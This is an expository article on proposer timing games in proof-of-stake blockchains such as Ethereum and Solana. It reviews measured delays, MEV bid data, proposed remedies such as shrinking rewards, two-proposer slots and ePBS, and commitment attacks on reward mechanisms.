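Since either all attesters vote for a block or none do, the threshold γ never matters in this equilibrium. The players' patience does not matter either, unlike in the folk theorem, because each player's income comes from its own slot.

The players have no reason to prefer one target to another. If μ is 0.0065 ETH per second and α is 0.034 ETH, a proposer earns 0.112 ETH per block when everyone publishes at second 0, and the same 0.112 ETH when everyone publishes at second 3, because successive blocks are 12 seconds apart in both cases. The chance that a vote is fresh is

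1 − (1 + Δ/θ) · e^(−Δ/θ),

which does not contain Δ* at all. A proposer gains only by being later than the one before it. If one of them could wait two seconds unpunished, it would earn 0.125 ETH, and the next proposer, publishing on schedule, would earn 0.099 ETH. Delay moves income from one proposer to the next without creating any.

### What the attesters can see

The attesters' strategy depends on when the proposer released its block, but attesters only observe when it arrives. A block that arrives at second 4 may have left at second 0 and travelled slowly, or left at second 3.5 and travelled quickly. Alpturer and colleagues include this uncertainty in their model and say that random delays distinguish it from the 2023 model. The 2023 model also has random delays, but it lets attesters act as if they knew when the block was released.

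A second problem with the timing is that if the target is second 3 and a proposer publishes at second 5, the attesters punish it with votes cast at second 0, before it has done anything wrong. The model allows this because the proposer commits to a release time before the attesters choose when to vote, but real attesters have to wait to see when the block is published.

What they can enforce is a deadline for arrival, and this is what Ethereum has. Suppose they vote for a block if they receive it by second 4 and against it otherwise. With exponential delays averaging one second, a block published *s* seconds before the deadline reaches a share 1 − e^(−*s*) of them in time. The proposer then waits until this share is just large enough:

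| Votes the block needs | Latest safe release | Attesters who miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.5 s | 60% |
| 50% | 3.3 s | 50% |
| 67% | 2.9 s | 33% |
| 90% | 1.7 s | 10% |

When the proposer also chooses when to publish, the threshold, which was irrelevant in Proposition 1, determines how long the proposer can wait. Attesters who miss the block vote against it and lose their reward because the block becomes canonical anyway.

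Attesters would do better to wait. In the first row, if proposers behave as expected, an attester that has received nothing by second 4 knows that the block is on its way and already has the votes it needs, so a vote against it earns nothing. By second 7 the block has a 95% chance of having arrived, and a vote cast then can still reach the next proposer, who publishes at second 15.5. But if every attester waits until second 7, proposers can publish at second 6.5, which gives attesters a reason to wait even longer. This is the bad outcome that the open-problem post warned about.

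Better detection would not remove this incentive, because an attester earns its reward by voting with the majority even when it is certain that the proposer delayed on purpose.

A common deadline therefore remains possible, but individual attesters have a reason to wait past it, and a proposer can delay publishing for as long as it allows. Two things help keep the deadline stable in Ethereum. Attesters who wait past second 8 risk having their attestations left out of the bundles that aggregators send to the next proposer. Nearly everyone also runs software with the same default, which Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues identify as the point on which attesters coordinate.

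The model also has a stricter vote requirement than Ethereum. As a reply to *Timing games in Proof-of-Stake* points out, a block without a competitor can become canonical with no votes, since the next proposer normally extends it. Votes matter only if the next proposer tries to replace the block, which the boost makes possible when the block has less than 40% of the votes.

### What a second was worth in 2023

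Most Ethereum proposers delay publication by requesting their block later. They use MEV-Boost, an auction outside the protocol in which specialised builders assemble blocks and send them with bids to trusted intermediaries called relays. When its turn comes, the proposer asks the relays for the best bid and signs that block's header without seeing the contents. The relay then publishes the whole block.

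Researchers can estimate the value of time from the bids. *Time is Money* uses more than 150 million bids that one relay received in March and April 2023, covering just under 185,000 slots. After adjusting for differences in value between slots, it fits a line through the bids by arrival time and finds that they rose by 0.0065 ETH per second. *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* (Öz, Kraner and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.0057 ETH per second, based on 480,000 distinct bids in 750 slots at three relays. Most bids in the larger sample arrived between four seconds before the start of the slot and one second after it, so the estimate is less certain for a proposer that waits until three seconds into the slot.

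The gain from waiting is large compared with the risk. Öz and colleagues put the median MEV payment at 0.048 ETH per block and the protocol's own reward for proposing at 0.034 ETH, for a total of 0.082 ETH. At that total, waiting one more second is worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing the block by less than about seven percentage points. In their sample of 12,500 slots from late March 2023, only 28 published blocks, or 0.22%, dropped out of the chain.

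Neither study, however, found evidence that proposers were exploiting this on purpose. In *Time is Money*, proposers signed the median winning bid 774 milliseconds into the slot, which is late under the rules. To find out why, *Time is Money* timed the gap between a proposer's request for a header and the return of the signed header in 1,241 slots. The median gap was 418 milliseconds, about three quarters of the time between a bid becoming available and its signature. A proposer stalling on purpose would delay the request, which comes before this gap, so most of the lateness came from slow signing. The exchanges Coinbase and Kraken were among the slowest, possibly because they sign on separate, more secure machines.

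Öz and colleagues compared each winning bid with the highest bid in the same slot. In 94% of 8,121 blocks, the winning bid arrived before the highest bid, typically by one second. Proposers typically lost only 0.001 ETH, but the losses totaled 931 ETH, or about 0.12 ETH per block, because a few slots had very large late bids. A proposer cannot know in advance which slots those will be.

Their data on risk are mixed. The median winning bid came at 1.1 seconds for blocks that dropped out and 0.2 seconds for the others. Yet 130 blocks with bids later than 1.1 seconds survived. Only 27 of the 8,121 blocks got less than 40% of the votes. For 23 of these, the next proposer was on time and could have used its boost to replace the block, but none did.

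### How much delay the chain can absorb

Öz and colleagues simulated the effect of many proposers delaying their blocks. Their network had 128 validators, each connected to eight others on average, and a message took an average of three seconds to pass between neighbors. They varied the share of proposers who delay and the length of the delay, ran each setting 20 times for 1,000 seconds, and counted how many blocks ended up in the chain. Delays made little difference until they reached about nine seconds, the length of a slot minus the average transmission time. With longer delays, more blocks were lost as the share of delayers rose, but only until it reached half. The damage is worst when a punctual proposer follows a late one, and such pairs are most common when the two groups are equal in size.

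Nine seconds is far too long for a single proposer to wait. A block published at second 6 would reach real attesters after they had voted for its parent, and the next proposer could use the boost to replace it. Öz and colleagues mention neither the boost nor the late-block rule when describing their simulation. Their result suggests that the chain keeps growing when proposers are a few seconds late, but it doesn't show whether the late blocks stay in the chain.

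### Deliberate delay on Ethereum

By August 2024 the delays had become deliberate. *On Attestations, Block Propagation, and Timing Games* describes how Kiln, a company that runs validators for others, published its blocks later and later, until they appeared 3 to 3.5 seconds into the slot. About 10% of the attesters, roughly 3,200 of 32,000, then voted for the wrong block, and each lost about a quarter of its reward for the epoch. At 2023 protocol rewards, their combined loss is roughly 0.006 ETH per late block, about as much as the proposer gained from one second of waiting.

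Kiln stopped well short of the 40% limit, which makes sense for a proposer that does not know exactly how many attesters will see its block. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) links late blocks to missed slots in data from the same summer, with Kiln's blocks among the most delayed. But it also notes that sophisticated operators had tuned their delays to keep such losses small.

Kiln's own attesters handled these late blocks better than most others did. When a Kiln block dropped out of the chain, more than 10% of Kiln's attesters had voted for it, while other operators' attesters had mostly voted for its parent. The post leaves open whether Kiln coordinated its votes to save its blocks or whether its validators run close together and receive each other's blocks first.

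Votes of this kind would allow a large operator to wait longer. *On Proposer Timing Games and Economies of Scale* considers a proposer whose operator controls a share *x* of the attesters and makes them hold their votes for its block. If the others have already cast a share *C* of their votes, the block can still reach 40% as long as

*x* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *x*) ≥ 0.4.

From measured voting times, the post concludes that an operator with 30% of the validators can wait 0.8 seconds longer than one with 5%, though the formula and voting times it prints give about 0.7. The estimate is rough because those times come from ordinary slots, where many attesters vote early after seeing a block. Attesters who follow the rules wait until second 4 if they have no block to vote for.

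*An analysis of attestation timings in a 6-s slot* provides more recent measurements for the whole network, covering about 51,000 slots from August 2025. The slowest 5% of blocks arrived more than 3.3 seconds into the slot. But 95% of blocks arrived within about 0.8 seconds of a relay publishing them, and their size made almost no difference. Most of the time before a late block arrived was therefore not spent on transmission.

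For May 2026, ethPandaOps' *When Self-Built Blocks Arrive* (2026) gives the arrival times of all 222,430 canonical blocks:

| How the proposer got its block | Share of blocks | Typical arrival |
|---|---|---|
| From a relay | 93.3% | 1.45 s |
| Built it after relays failed to deliver | about 5% | 1.45 s |
| Built it, not registered with any relay | about 1% | 0.51 s |

So a proposer with no auction to wait for publishes almost a second earlier. Timing varies widely between operators even when they build their own blocks. Ether.fi's blocks arrived at around 0.4 seconds, and Coinbase's and Kiln's at 2.5 to 3 seconds.

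The second row also affects how to read the 21 months of data in *Is the slot-0 reorg cost fixable?*. Among surviving blocks in an epoch's first slot, those from relays came only 0.19 seconds later than self-built ones, and the post infers that timing games at the relays add little delay. But if most self-builders first waited in vain for a relay, both groups contain the same delay and the comparison would not show it. One reply to the post makes a similar point about Upbit, the exchange behind 18% of the lost first-slot blocks. Upbit rejects bids below a minimum. Because relays now tend to use all the time a proposer's software allows them, Upbit begins to broadcast its own block a full second after most of the network. The commenter suspects that this delay causes the lost blocks but has not tested it.

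According to Data Always in *The Geography of Block Building*, most relays now delay their response to a proposer so that they can deliver the best bid at the last moment. A proposer can therefore publish late without changing its own software.

This makes it harder to identify who delays on purpose. beaconcha.in's *MEV Timing Games*, a guide from a website that tracks Ethereum blocks, counts a proposal as on time up to 1.2 seconds and as aggressive beyond 2.6 seconds. It warns that slow relays, slow signing and long distances can push a proposer past 1.2 seconds unintentionally, so only a consistent pattern near the upper end indicates intent. ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) compared operators with each other during a week in January 2026. It flagged 18 of 453 as suspect because their typical block came more than two standard deviations later than the average. Revolut and Kelp were the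 latest of those it listed by name. In a normal distribution, about ten of 453 operators would be that late by chance. This method also cannot detect a delay that all operators share.

Missed slots have not become more common. In the sample from March 2023, 1.2% of slots added no block to the chain. In August 2025 proposers missed 207 of the 51,000 slots, or 0.4%, and the block count for May 2026 implies that 0.3% of slots had no canonical block. Proposers have evidently learned to wait without losing many blocks, but these figures do not show that waiting is harmless, because software and networks have also improved.

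A second of delay may no longer be worth 0.0065 ETH. The same commenter on the first-slot study reports that block values have declined for two years because applications keep more of the MEV and users pay lower fees. beaconcha.in cites estimates that the best timing raises a validator's total annual return by 1% to 2%.

### Longer turns on Solana

Solana is a proof-of-stake blockchain that targets 400-millisecond slots. Its slots lengthen when a block is late, because the next proposer's turn starts later. Solana's rules allow some lateness, known as grace ticks, so that remote validators do not lose their blocks.

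Blockworks' *Behind the scenes of Solana's slow validator problem* reported that in mid-June 2025 the operators Galaxy and Kiln had median block times above 570 milliseconds, while a third, Temporal, had a median of 475. Kiln's co-founder confirmed that the company had delayed its blocks for a while but said it had stopped. Galaxy defended slightly slower blocks as a way to earn more for its clients, but said it had brought its block times back within an acceptable range. The practice continued, and Protos' *Solana validators play delay games* reported that the average slot had become 2.5% longer since 5 August.

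Another operator, Chorus One, measured the gain by delaying its own blocks. Natale (2025), in *Timing Games on Solana*, describes the experiment, which ran from 25 June to 20 July 2025 with slots of about 480 milliseconds. Chorus One also changed how it handled bundles, the packages of transactions that bring in most MEV, and compared its income with that of other large staking providers:

| Setup | Change in fees | Change in MEV | Gain in annual return |
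|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and better bundle handling | +24.5% | +32.6% | 0.27 percentage points |
| Delay only | +10.0% | not reported | 0.08 points |
| Better bundle handling only | +14.7% | +3.3% | 0.12 points |

The setups ran one after the other, so changes in the market may explain part of the differences. A company that sells staking services also has an interest in the result.

Natale doubts that the extra income came from the next proposer, as it does on Ethereum. The delayed blocks held about 550 transactions, compared with 450 in other blocks, so transactions per second hardly changed. Blocks that followed a delayed one were also fuller than average. Validators running a different program, Firedancer, filled their blocks equally well without delay. Natale concludes that the usual software, Agave, packs transactions inefficiently and needed more time.

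Slower slots also reduce the new coins that other validators receive. Solana issues a fixed amount of new coins per epoch, and an epoch is a fixed number of slots, so slower slots mean fewer new coins per year. A validator with 0.2% of the stake that stretches its own slots by a fifth lowers everyone's issuance by only 0.04%, while Chorus One's total rewards rose by 3% with delay and better bundle handling combined. If all validators stretched their slots by a fifth, issuance would fall by 17%, and according to Natale, the extra fees and MEV would typically not make up for the loss.

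## Can the rules be changed so that prompt publication is an equilibrium?

Solana's validators would probably all earn more if none of them delayed, yet each gains by delaying. On Ethereum, a late proposer takes income from the next one, and the attesters who could stop it earn more by allowing it. *Let Leaders Play Games* examines several simple remedies, which tend to fail. If a relay refused late bids, builders and proposers would switch to one that accepts them. A fine for missed slots would also penalize proposers whose connection failed. Giving each block's fees to the next proposer would remove the gain from waiting, but proposers could then publish empty blocks without losing income. Other proposals change the payoffs or the order of moves more thoroughly.

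### When one late block delays all the others

Some proof-of-stake protocols have no fixed slots. A new round can begin as soon as the next proposer has the previous block and votes from a quorum, usually two thirds of the validators. If a proposer publishes nothing before a timeout, the others move on without it. Such protocols are "optimistically responsive", meaning they run at the speed of the network when nothing goes wrong. A late block in these protocols postpones every later block, whereas in Ethereum the next slot still starts on schedule.

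Alpturer and colleagues therefore define a validator's payoff as its long-run income per unit of time:

(block rewards and MEV from the rounds it proposes) / (total duration of all rounds).

When a validator delays a block, the numerator rises only for that validator, but the denominator rises for everyone. Suppose 100 validators take turns at random, each block pays a reward of 1, and MEV grows by 0.1 per second.

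| | Rounds of 0.4 s | Rounds of 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Reward plus MEV per block | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Income of all validators per second | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Income of each validator per second | 0.026 | 0.011 |

The validators face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more than twice as much when rounds are short, but a validator that alone delays its block by 0.6 seconds gains 0.06 in MEV and loses only 0.6 × 0.026 = 0.0156 from the longer round. The other 99 validators together lose about 1.5. Delaying is also profitable when everyone else is slow, since each second of delay then costs the delayer only 0.011.

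A larger operator bears more of the loss from its own delays. An operator with a share *s* of the turns loses 2.6*s* and gains 0.1 for each second of delay, so above a share of 3.8% it prefers to publish at once if the others do. If the others wait a full second, the threshold rises to 9.1%. An operator with 5% would therefore publish promptly only if the others did.

One proposed remedy gives each proposer a fixed stretch of time instead of a single block, so that working faster means publishing more blocks. Alpturer and colleagues object that the proposer could save its most profitable trades for its last block. If arbitrage profits grow with the 3/2 power of time, waiting four times as long brings eight times the profit, which is twice the total from four short waits.

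### A reward that shrinks with time

Their own remedy is a block reward that falls as the round gets longer. The protocol has no reliable clock, and proposers can falsify timestamps, so the other validators measure the time. Each reports how long after the previous block the new one arrived, and the protocol uses the *m*-th shortest report. The reward starts at *b*₀, falls by *b* per second and reaches zero at the timeout.

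Theorem 4.1 states that publishing at once and reporting honestly is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in the version for players who are uncertain about message delays. It has two conditions:

- The sum of MEV and block reward must fall as the round gets longer. If MEV grows by μ per second, this means *b* > μ.
- With *n* validators and a quorum of *c*, *m* must be greater than *n* − *c*.

The first condition makes waiting unprofitable. If the reward in the example falls from 1 to 0 over three seconds, a delay of 0.6 seconds still gains 0.06 in MEV but now loses 0.2 in block reward as well as time.

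The second condition prevents slow connections from hiding a delay. With 100 validators and a quorum of 67, *m* must be at least 34. By the time the proposer can publish, at least 67 validators have received the previous block, so their clocks are running and they will report at least the full delay. At most 33 others can honestly report less, because the previous block reached them late. The 34th shortest report therefore includes the full delay.

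Honest reporting is a weaker part of the equilibrium. Validators report only on other validators' blocks, so their reports never affect their own income, and they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If the rewards are new coins, validators even have a slight incentive to exaggerate, since smaller rewards for others make their own coins worth more. Alpturer and colleagues consider this effect negligible for a single validator, whose report can only shift the result from one validator's measurement to the next.

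Another possible rule lowers a late proposer's chance of future turns. This gives validators a motive to lie in their reports, because lowering one validator's chance raises everyone else's. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule only if no single report can decide the outcome.

The reward has to start above μ times the length of the timeout, because it must fall faster than MEV grows and reach zero only at the timeout. At Ethereum's 2023 rate of 0.0065 ETH per second and a limit of 12 seconds, this is 0.078 ETH. The proposer's own reward was about 0.034 ETH at the time, so it would have to more than double, at the expense of either the attesters or everyone who holds ETH. Alpturer and colleagues consider this feasible because Ethereum pays out much more than 0.078 ETH per block in total, though most of that goes to attesters.

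### False reports by groups

A group of validators could report zero for each other's blocks and then delay without penalty. The minimum of *m* = 34 offers no protection, since one false report may be enough to hide a delay. A higher *m* helps, but if it is too high, a few absent validators can leave the protocol with too few reports, and the proposer then gets no reward. Alpturer and colleagues suggest two thirds.

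With *m* = 67, a group of up to 33 out of 100 validators cannot hide a delay. At least 34 honest members of the quorum report it in full, so at most 66 reports can be shorter. Members of such a group still gain a little by reporting zero for each other, because this removes the penalty for ordinary network delay, but they publish at once. A single owner of the same size gains nothing by deviating. (The model assumes that its computers are in one place, so the delay between them is already zero.)

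The paper has only an informal argument about groups of 34 to 66 separate validators. A validator could secretly join several groups, collect enough false reports to hide a long delay, and slow down its own partners. Validators would expect this and be reluctant to join any group. The argument assumes that members cannot detect this behavior, and it does not apply to a single owner of 34 to 66 validators.

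A group of 67 or more validators can set the measured time to zero by itself. Alpturer and colleagues prove that many members of such a group would be better off if everyone were honest, provided that the average measured round is short compared with the timeout for at least 66 of the 100 validators. With a two-thirds quorum, the average measured round can be at most about one seventh of the timeout. Their example of reasonable settings, 0.5-second rounds and a 2.5-second timeout, does not meet this condition, although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

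The earlier example does meet it, with rounds of 0.4 seconds and a timeout of three seconds. Suppose 80 validators collude and each publishes just before the timeout. A member then earns 0.0052 per second, compared with 0.0227 if all 100 validators were honest. But a member that leaves on its own earns only 0.0037, because the other 79 keep delaying and now report its blocks truthfully. The group breaks up only if enough members leave together, and the theorem does not show how they would coordinate.

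The shrinking reward also widens the income gap between well-connected and remote validators. In one of the paper's models, validators are evenly spaced along a line. If the timeout is five times as long as the slowest validator's earliest start and the reward falls 1.5 times as fast as MEV grows, a validator in the middle earns up to about 10% more than one at the end. With a fixed reward, the gap stays below 8%, and is smaller still if the reward is large. Some gap remains because a well-connected validator can then wait longer before publishing. The main text gives the extra unfairness of the shrinking reward over the fixed one as a couple of percentage points, while the appendix gives it as up to 8%.

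### Two proposers in one slot

In *Let Leaders Play Games*, proposers compete for the attesters' attention instead. The protocol it describes, 2-Prop, keeps Ethereum's fixed slots but gives each slot two proposers:

1. Both proposers publish a block.
2. Each attester attests to every valid block that arrives before the deadline and reports which one arrived first.
3. A block qualifies if more than two thirds of the attesters attest to it. If both qualify, a random draw picks the one that joins the chain.
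4. If only one block qualifies, its proposer gets all the fees and MEV from it. If both qualify, the proposers share the income from the chosen block in proportion to how many attesters received each one first.

The draw keeps a fast proposer from winning every time and driving slower ones out. Without the sharing rule, the draw would not be enough to make proposers publish promptly, because a late block that still qualified would have an even chance of earning its full value.

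Suppose two proposers have equally good connections, and each block reaches each attester after a random delay, exponentially distributed with a mean of one second. If both proposers publish immediately, each expects half of the income. If one waits one second, its block arrives first at only 18% of the attesters. The paper's data on about 30,000 blocks suggest that a block gains about 3% in value per second. Since the draw picks the later block only half the time, the shared income grows by 1.5% on average. The late proposer's expected income therefore drops from 0.50 to 0.19 of a block's initial value, even if its block always qualifies.

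Theorem 1 generalises this. If both proposers have the same distribution of delays, and blocks published at the start of the slot always reach all attesters before the deadline, then publishing at once is a Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the value of a block grows much faster than in the data, as long as it at most doubles over the four seconds before the deadline.

For proposers with unequal connections, the paper computes equilibria numerically, with delays in steps of 0.05 seconds and the fastest growth that the theorem allows. If the faster proposer's blocks take one second on average, that proposer would wait 2.3 seconds under Ethereum's present rule of one proposer per slot.

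| Average delay of the slower proposer's blocks | Faster proposer waits | Faster proposer's income | Slower proposer's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 0 s | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 3.0 s | 0 s | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3.5 s | 0.75 s | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 4.0 s | 2.15 s | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| 5.0 s | 2.3 s | 1.41 | 0.11 |

The slower proposer never waits in these cases. The faster one starts to wait when the slower one often misses the deadline, because it then has little competition. Such slow proposers should be rare on Ethereum, where blocks normally spread within a second.

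The model assumes that attesters report the order of arrival honestly, although their own pay does not depend on it. An operator that runs 30% of the attesters could have them all report that its own block arrived first. In the one-second example, its proposer would then get 65% of the income by publishing at once and 43% by waiting, so waiting would still earn it less. Collusion between the two proposers is more damaging, because neither then needs to publish promptly. According to the paper, this requires one group to hold both positions, which happens in 9% of slots for a group with 30% of the stake. The scheme also uses extra bandwidth in every slot, because the network carries two blocks and normally discards one.

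### Who moves when a builder joins the slot

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, includes neither scheme. It instead includes EIP-7732 (enshrined proposer-builder separation, or ePBS), which moves the sale of blocks from relays into the protocol. This is meant to make trusted relays unnecessary and give blocks more time to spread. The upgrade is not yet live, so all predictions about behaviour under the new rules come from models and older data.

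The upgrade turns a slot into a longer game:

1. Builders send the proposer signed bids. Each bid names a price and commits the builder to particular contents.
2. The proposer picks a bid and publishes a small block that includes it. The builder now owes the price, which the protocol takes from its deposit.
3. Attesters vote on the proposer's block without having seen the contents.
4. The builder publishes the contents, or withholds them.
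5. A separate committee votes on whether the contents arrived in time.
6. The next proposer moves. If the contents did not arrive, the slot stays empty and its transactions have to wait.

With a relay, the builder has no move after the proposer signs, because the relay publishes the whole block. Step 4 gives the builder a choice, and the proposer has little reason to care what the builder chooses, since the proposer collects the price either way.

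### The builder's free option

The choice is valuable because prices change between steps 2 and 4. Suppose a block earns its builder 0.05 ETH from ordinary transactions and also buys tokens worth 10 ETH on an on-chain exchange. By the deadline, the token's price on outside exchanges has risen or fallen by 1%, with equal probability. A builder that always publishes gains 0.15 ETH or loses 0.05 ETH, for an average gain of 0.05 ETH. A builder that withholds the contents only if the price falls gains 0.15 ETH or nothing, for an average of 0.075 ETH. The builder owes the proposer the same amount in every case, so this payment does not affect the decision.

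*The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) calls this a free option because the protocol does not punish the builder for using it. The option also encourages larger bets. With tokens worth 20 ETH, the average gain in the example rises to 0.125 ETH for a builder that uses the option but stays at 0.05 ETH for one that always publishes.

The bet is limited because large purchases drive up the price on the blockchain exchange. Let *L* be the value of the exchange's reserves of the token, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outside price change before the deadline. In a common type of exchange, buying tokens worth *y* costs about *y* + *y*²/*L*. If the token starts out correctly priced and the block has no other income, Mazorra and colleagues find that the best purchase is 0.61σ*L*. The builder then profits only if the outside price rises by more than 0.61σ. If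 price changes are normally distributed, this happens 27% of the time, so the builder would leave 73% of such slots empty. The builder's profits come from the people who supply the exchange's reserves.

A builder who withholds a block avoids its bad trades but also gives up its ordinary income, which makes withholding less attractive. To estimate how often withholding would have paid, Mazorra and colleagues examined 1.9 million Ethereum blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. They tracked the value of each block's trades for eight seconds at prices on the exchange Binance, treating the builder and the traders as one firm. Withholding would have paid in 0.82% of blocks, but in about 6% on the most volatile days. In one block by the builder Titan, an initial profit of 0.058 ETH became a loss of 0.064 ETH after eight seconds.

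The rate also varied between builders. It was 0.66% for Titan, which got 15% of its block value from trades between blockchain exchanges and outside ones, and 23% for gigabuilder, a tiny builder that got 85% of its block value from such trades.

These figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because the builders of these blocks did not have the option and so had no reason to make the larger purchases that the option rewards. However, a large trade can move the price on Binance, which may exaggerate some of the losses. Repeated withholding would be less common, because the transactions left waiting after an empty slot make the next block more valuable. When Mazorra and colleagues included this effect, the rate dropped from 0.82% to 0.3%.

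The eight-second figure is based on the committee checking for the slowest data at second 10 and on that data needing two seconds to spread. If the committee voted at second 9, as in Ethereum's draft rules, about seven seconds would remain. A builder could also gain more time to decide by publishing most of the data early and holding back just enough to keep the rest unusable.

Shortening the window or adding a penalty would both reduce withholding:

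| Change | Reduction in profitable withholding |
|---|---|
| Window of 6 s instead of 8 s | more than 33% |
| Window of 4 s | more than 50% |
| Window of 2 s | more than 77% |
| Penalty of 0.075 ETH | about 75% |
| Penalty of 0.5 ETH | about 87% |

A shorter window removes some of the extra time the upgrade is meant to provide. A penalty also penalizes builders whose data is late by accident, and it makes entry harder for small builders. Mazorra and colleagues therefore tested a penalty that rises whenever a builder withholds and slowly falls otherwise. On the historical blocks, this penalty averaged only 0.104 ETH and reduced withholding to 0.096%, slightly less than with the fixed penalty of 0.5 ETH.

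### A proposer that waits for better bids

The upgrade does not stop proposers from waiting either. Under ePBS, the proposer sees the signed bids itself, so it can show early ones to other builders and ask for more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From PBS to ePBS*, model this as a game with two rounds of bidding:

1. Each builder knows what the block is worth to it and makes a first bid.
2. The proposer either accepts the highest bid and publishes, or defers and reveals any bids it chooses.
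3. After a deferral, builders may raise their bids but not lower them. Fast builders see the revealed bids first, while slow ones must send their second bid without seeing them.
4. The proposer publishes the block with the highest bid. A deferred block becomes canonical only with probability *k*, and nobody earns anything if it fails.

The winner pays its own bid. Suppose two builders each have a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In an ordinary single-round sealed-bid auction, each would bid half its value, and the proposer would earn 1/3 on average.

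Prompt publication can be an equilibrium in the two-round game if waiting is risky enough. No builder will bid more than the block is worth to it, so waiting can at most double the winning bid in this example, and the proposer does best to accept at once if *k* is one half or less. With ten builders, bids are already at 90% of value, so a 10% risk of losing the block is enough. This condition is only sufficient, but it is hard to meet on Ethereum, where proposers have learned to wait without losing many blocks. If at most one builder is fast, Liu and colleagues find that the outcome of the ordinary auction can be an equilibrium at any level of risk.

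With two or more fast builders, equilibria with delay also exist, whatever the risk. A builder that reveals a high value early gives the proposer a reason to look for a competitor who will drive up the price. Builders with low values therefore bid zero at first to hide them, while those with high values bid more than they would in an ordinary auction to settle the block at once. The proposer defers only if every first bid is zero. Economists call this a ratchet effect, a term also used when workers hold back effort because a good result would raise their targets.

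In the extreme case, all builders bid zero in the first round and the proposer always waits, because waiting is its best response to zero bids. The second round is then an ordinary auction for a block that may fail. With two builders and *k* = 0.9, the proposer earns 0.30 on average instead of 0.33, and the builders also earn 10% less.

Liu and colleagues also simulated players who learned by repeated play, with values based on two leading builders. As the proposer lost less by delaying, first bids revealed less and the proposer usually deferred. Builders' profits and the total gain fell below those in the ordinary auction.

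The proposer cannot credibly promise to stop after the first round. If it could bind itself completely, it could run the auction that maximises its income without any delay. A large operator or a relay with a reputation to protect may find such a promise easier to make than someone who runs a single validator, which would favour concentration. Liu and colleagues suggest enforcing the promise with a program in secure hardware that decides when to stop and which bids to reveal. In small computed examples, this raised the proposer's income by 25% to 27% over the ordinary auction.

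## What changes with a one-slot model, binding commitments, or one owner of many slots?

The proposer in Liu and colleagues' auction cannot make binding commitments, and neither can the players in most of the other games described so far. These games also cover successive slots, and many give each slot a different owner. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the conclusion about the protocol, even though its rules stay the same.

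### A game that ends after one slot

Chen and Golab (2024), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Validator Strategies in Ethereum 2.0*, model each slot as a separate Bayesian game. (Ethereum 2.0 is an older name for proof-of-stake Ethereum.) In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, and the players at first know only how likely each type is. Here, a validator's type is its role in the slot, proposer or attester. Once they know their own roles, all validators simultaneously choose whether to keep their computers online or switch them off for at least one epoch to save money.

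| Role | Payoff online | Payoff offline |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | the block's reward and fees | nothing |
| Attester | rewards for source, target and head | minus the source and target rewards |
| Attester during an inactivity leak | nothing | an inactivity penalty |

Staying online pays more in every row, whatever the other validators do, so everyone staying online is a Nash equilibrium (a Bayesian one, because the payoffs are averages over the possible roles). Staying online is also dominant *ex ante*, meaning it is the best plan before a validator learns its role, regardless of what others plan. Because it pays more in every row, it remains the best choice after the validator learns its role.

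The formulas subtract the same running cost from the online and offline payoffs, so switching off saves nothing and the result follows almost by assumption. Correcting this would hardly matter. In an example with 500,000 validators of 32 ETH each, an online attester earns about 13,700 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per epoch and an offline one loses about 10,100. The difference is worth about six cents at the late-2024 price of €2,400 per ETH. Running a 100-watt computer for an epoch uses about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, which costs well under a cent.

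Chen and Golab conclude that Ethereum's incentives are compatible with its rules. What they establish is that validators want to stay online. They leave MEV and more complex strategies to later research, but a longer list of actions would not be enough to bring back most of the deviations in the previous sections, because these need a second slot:

- A proposer has no earlier block to discard and no successor who might discard its own.
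- A proposer that publishes late takes no income from the next one.
- A hidden block has no later branch to overtake.
- Skipping a turn cannot improve anyone's chances of future turns.
- Attesters do not have to guess where the next proposer will build.

The last omission is also why the model can have a dominant strategy. An attester earns its head reward only through the next slot's block, which a one-slot game doesn't have, so the model grants the reward to everyone who is online. If the model included the next slot, an attester's best vote would depend on what the other attesters do.

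### The power to bind oneself

In the invented example at the start, the second of two successive proposers wants the first to publish promptly. Its threat to discard a late block is not credible, because building on the block earns it 3 and discarding it earns only 2. Suppose that, before the first proposer publishes, the second deposits 2 coins with a program that destroys them if it ever builds on a late block. Building on one would then leave it with only 1, so it would discard the block. Knowing this, the first proposer publishes promptly, since a sure 4 is better than the average of 3 it would get by delaying. The second proposer earns 4 instead of 3 and gets its deposit back.

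The second proposer gained by making one of its own options worse. It still moves last, but it has chosen its reply in advance, so the first proposer has to adapt to that reply. If the threat works, the second proposer never has to carry it out, so the threat does it no harm.

Here the commitment upholds the protocol, but *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* shows how a proposer can use one to break it. Suppose the proposer of slot 11 wants the transactions in block 10 for itself. Before slot 10 begins, it announces that its own block will include only votes for block 9. With 100 attesters and a boost of 40 votes, the proposer can discard block 10 if fewer than 40 attesters vote for that block. Otherwise it will extend block 10.

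An attester of slot 10 earns the head reward, 7*x*/27 out of a possible *x*, only if block 11 includes its vote and builds on the block it voted for:

| Outcome | Head reward for voting for block 9 | Head reward for voting for block 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 votes for block 10 | 7*x*/27 | 0 |
| At least 40 votes for block 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, votes for block 9 get into the chain but name the wrong block, while votes for block 10 name the right one but arrive too late. Excluded votes can still earn 20*x*/27 through a later block. Obeying the announcement is never worse than defying it and sometimes better, so it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to obey. The paper estimates that the proposer gains 0.071 ETH, or 56% more than an ordinary block brings.

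Without a binding commitment, the attesters could ignore the threat. If 60 of them voted for block 10, excluding those votes would cost the proposer 60*x*/7, or about 8.6*x*. The proposer therefore has to post collateral worth more than the most it could earn by including the votes, about 14.3*x* in this example. It may not need new money, because restaking services let a validator pledge its existing stake a second time. The threat costs the proposer nothing if everyone obeys, since there are no votes to exclude, but if the attack fails, it loses its share of the rewards for the defiant votes.

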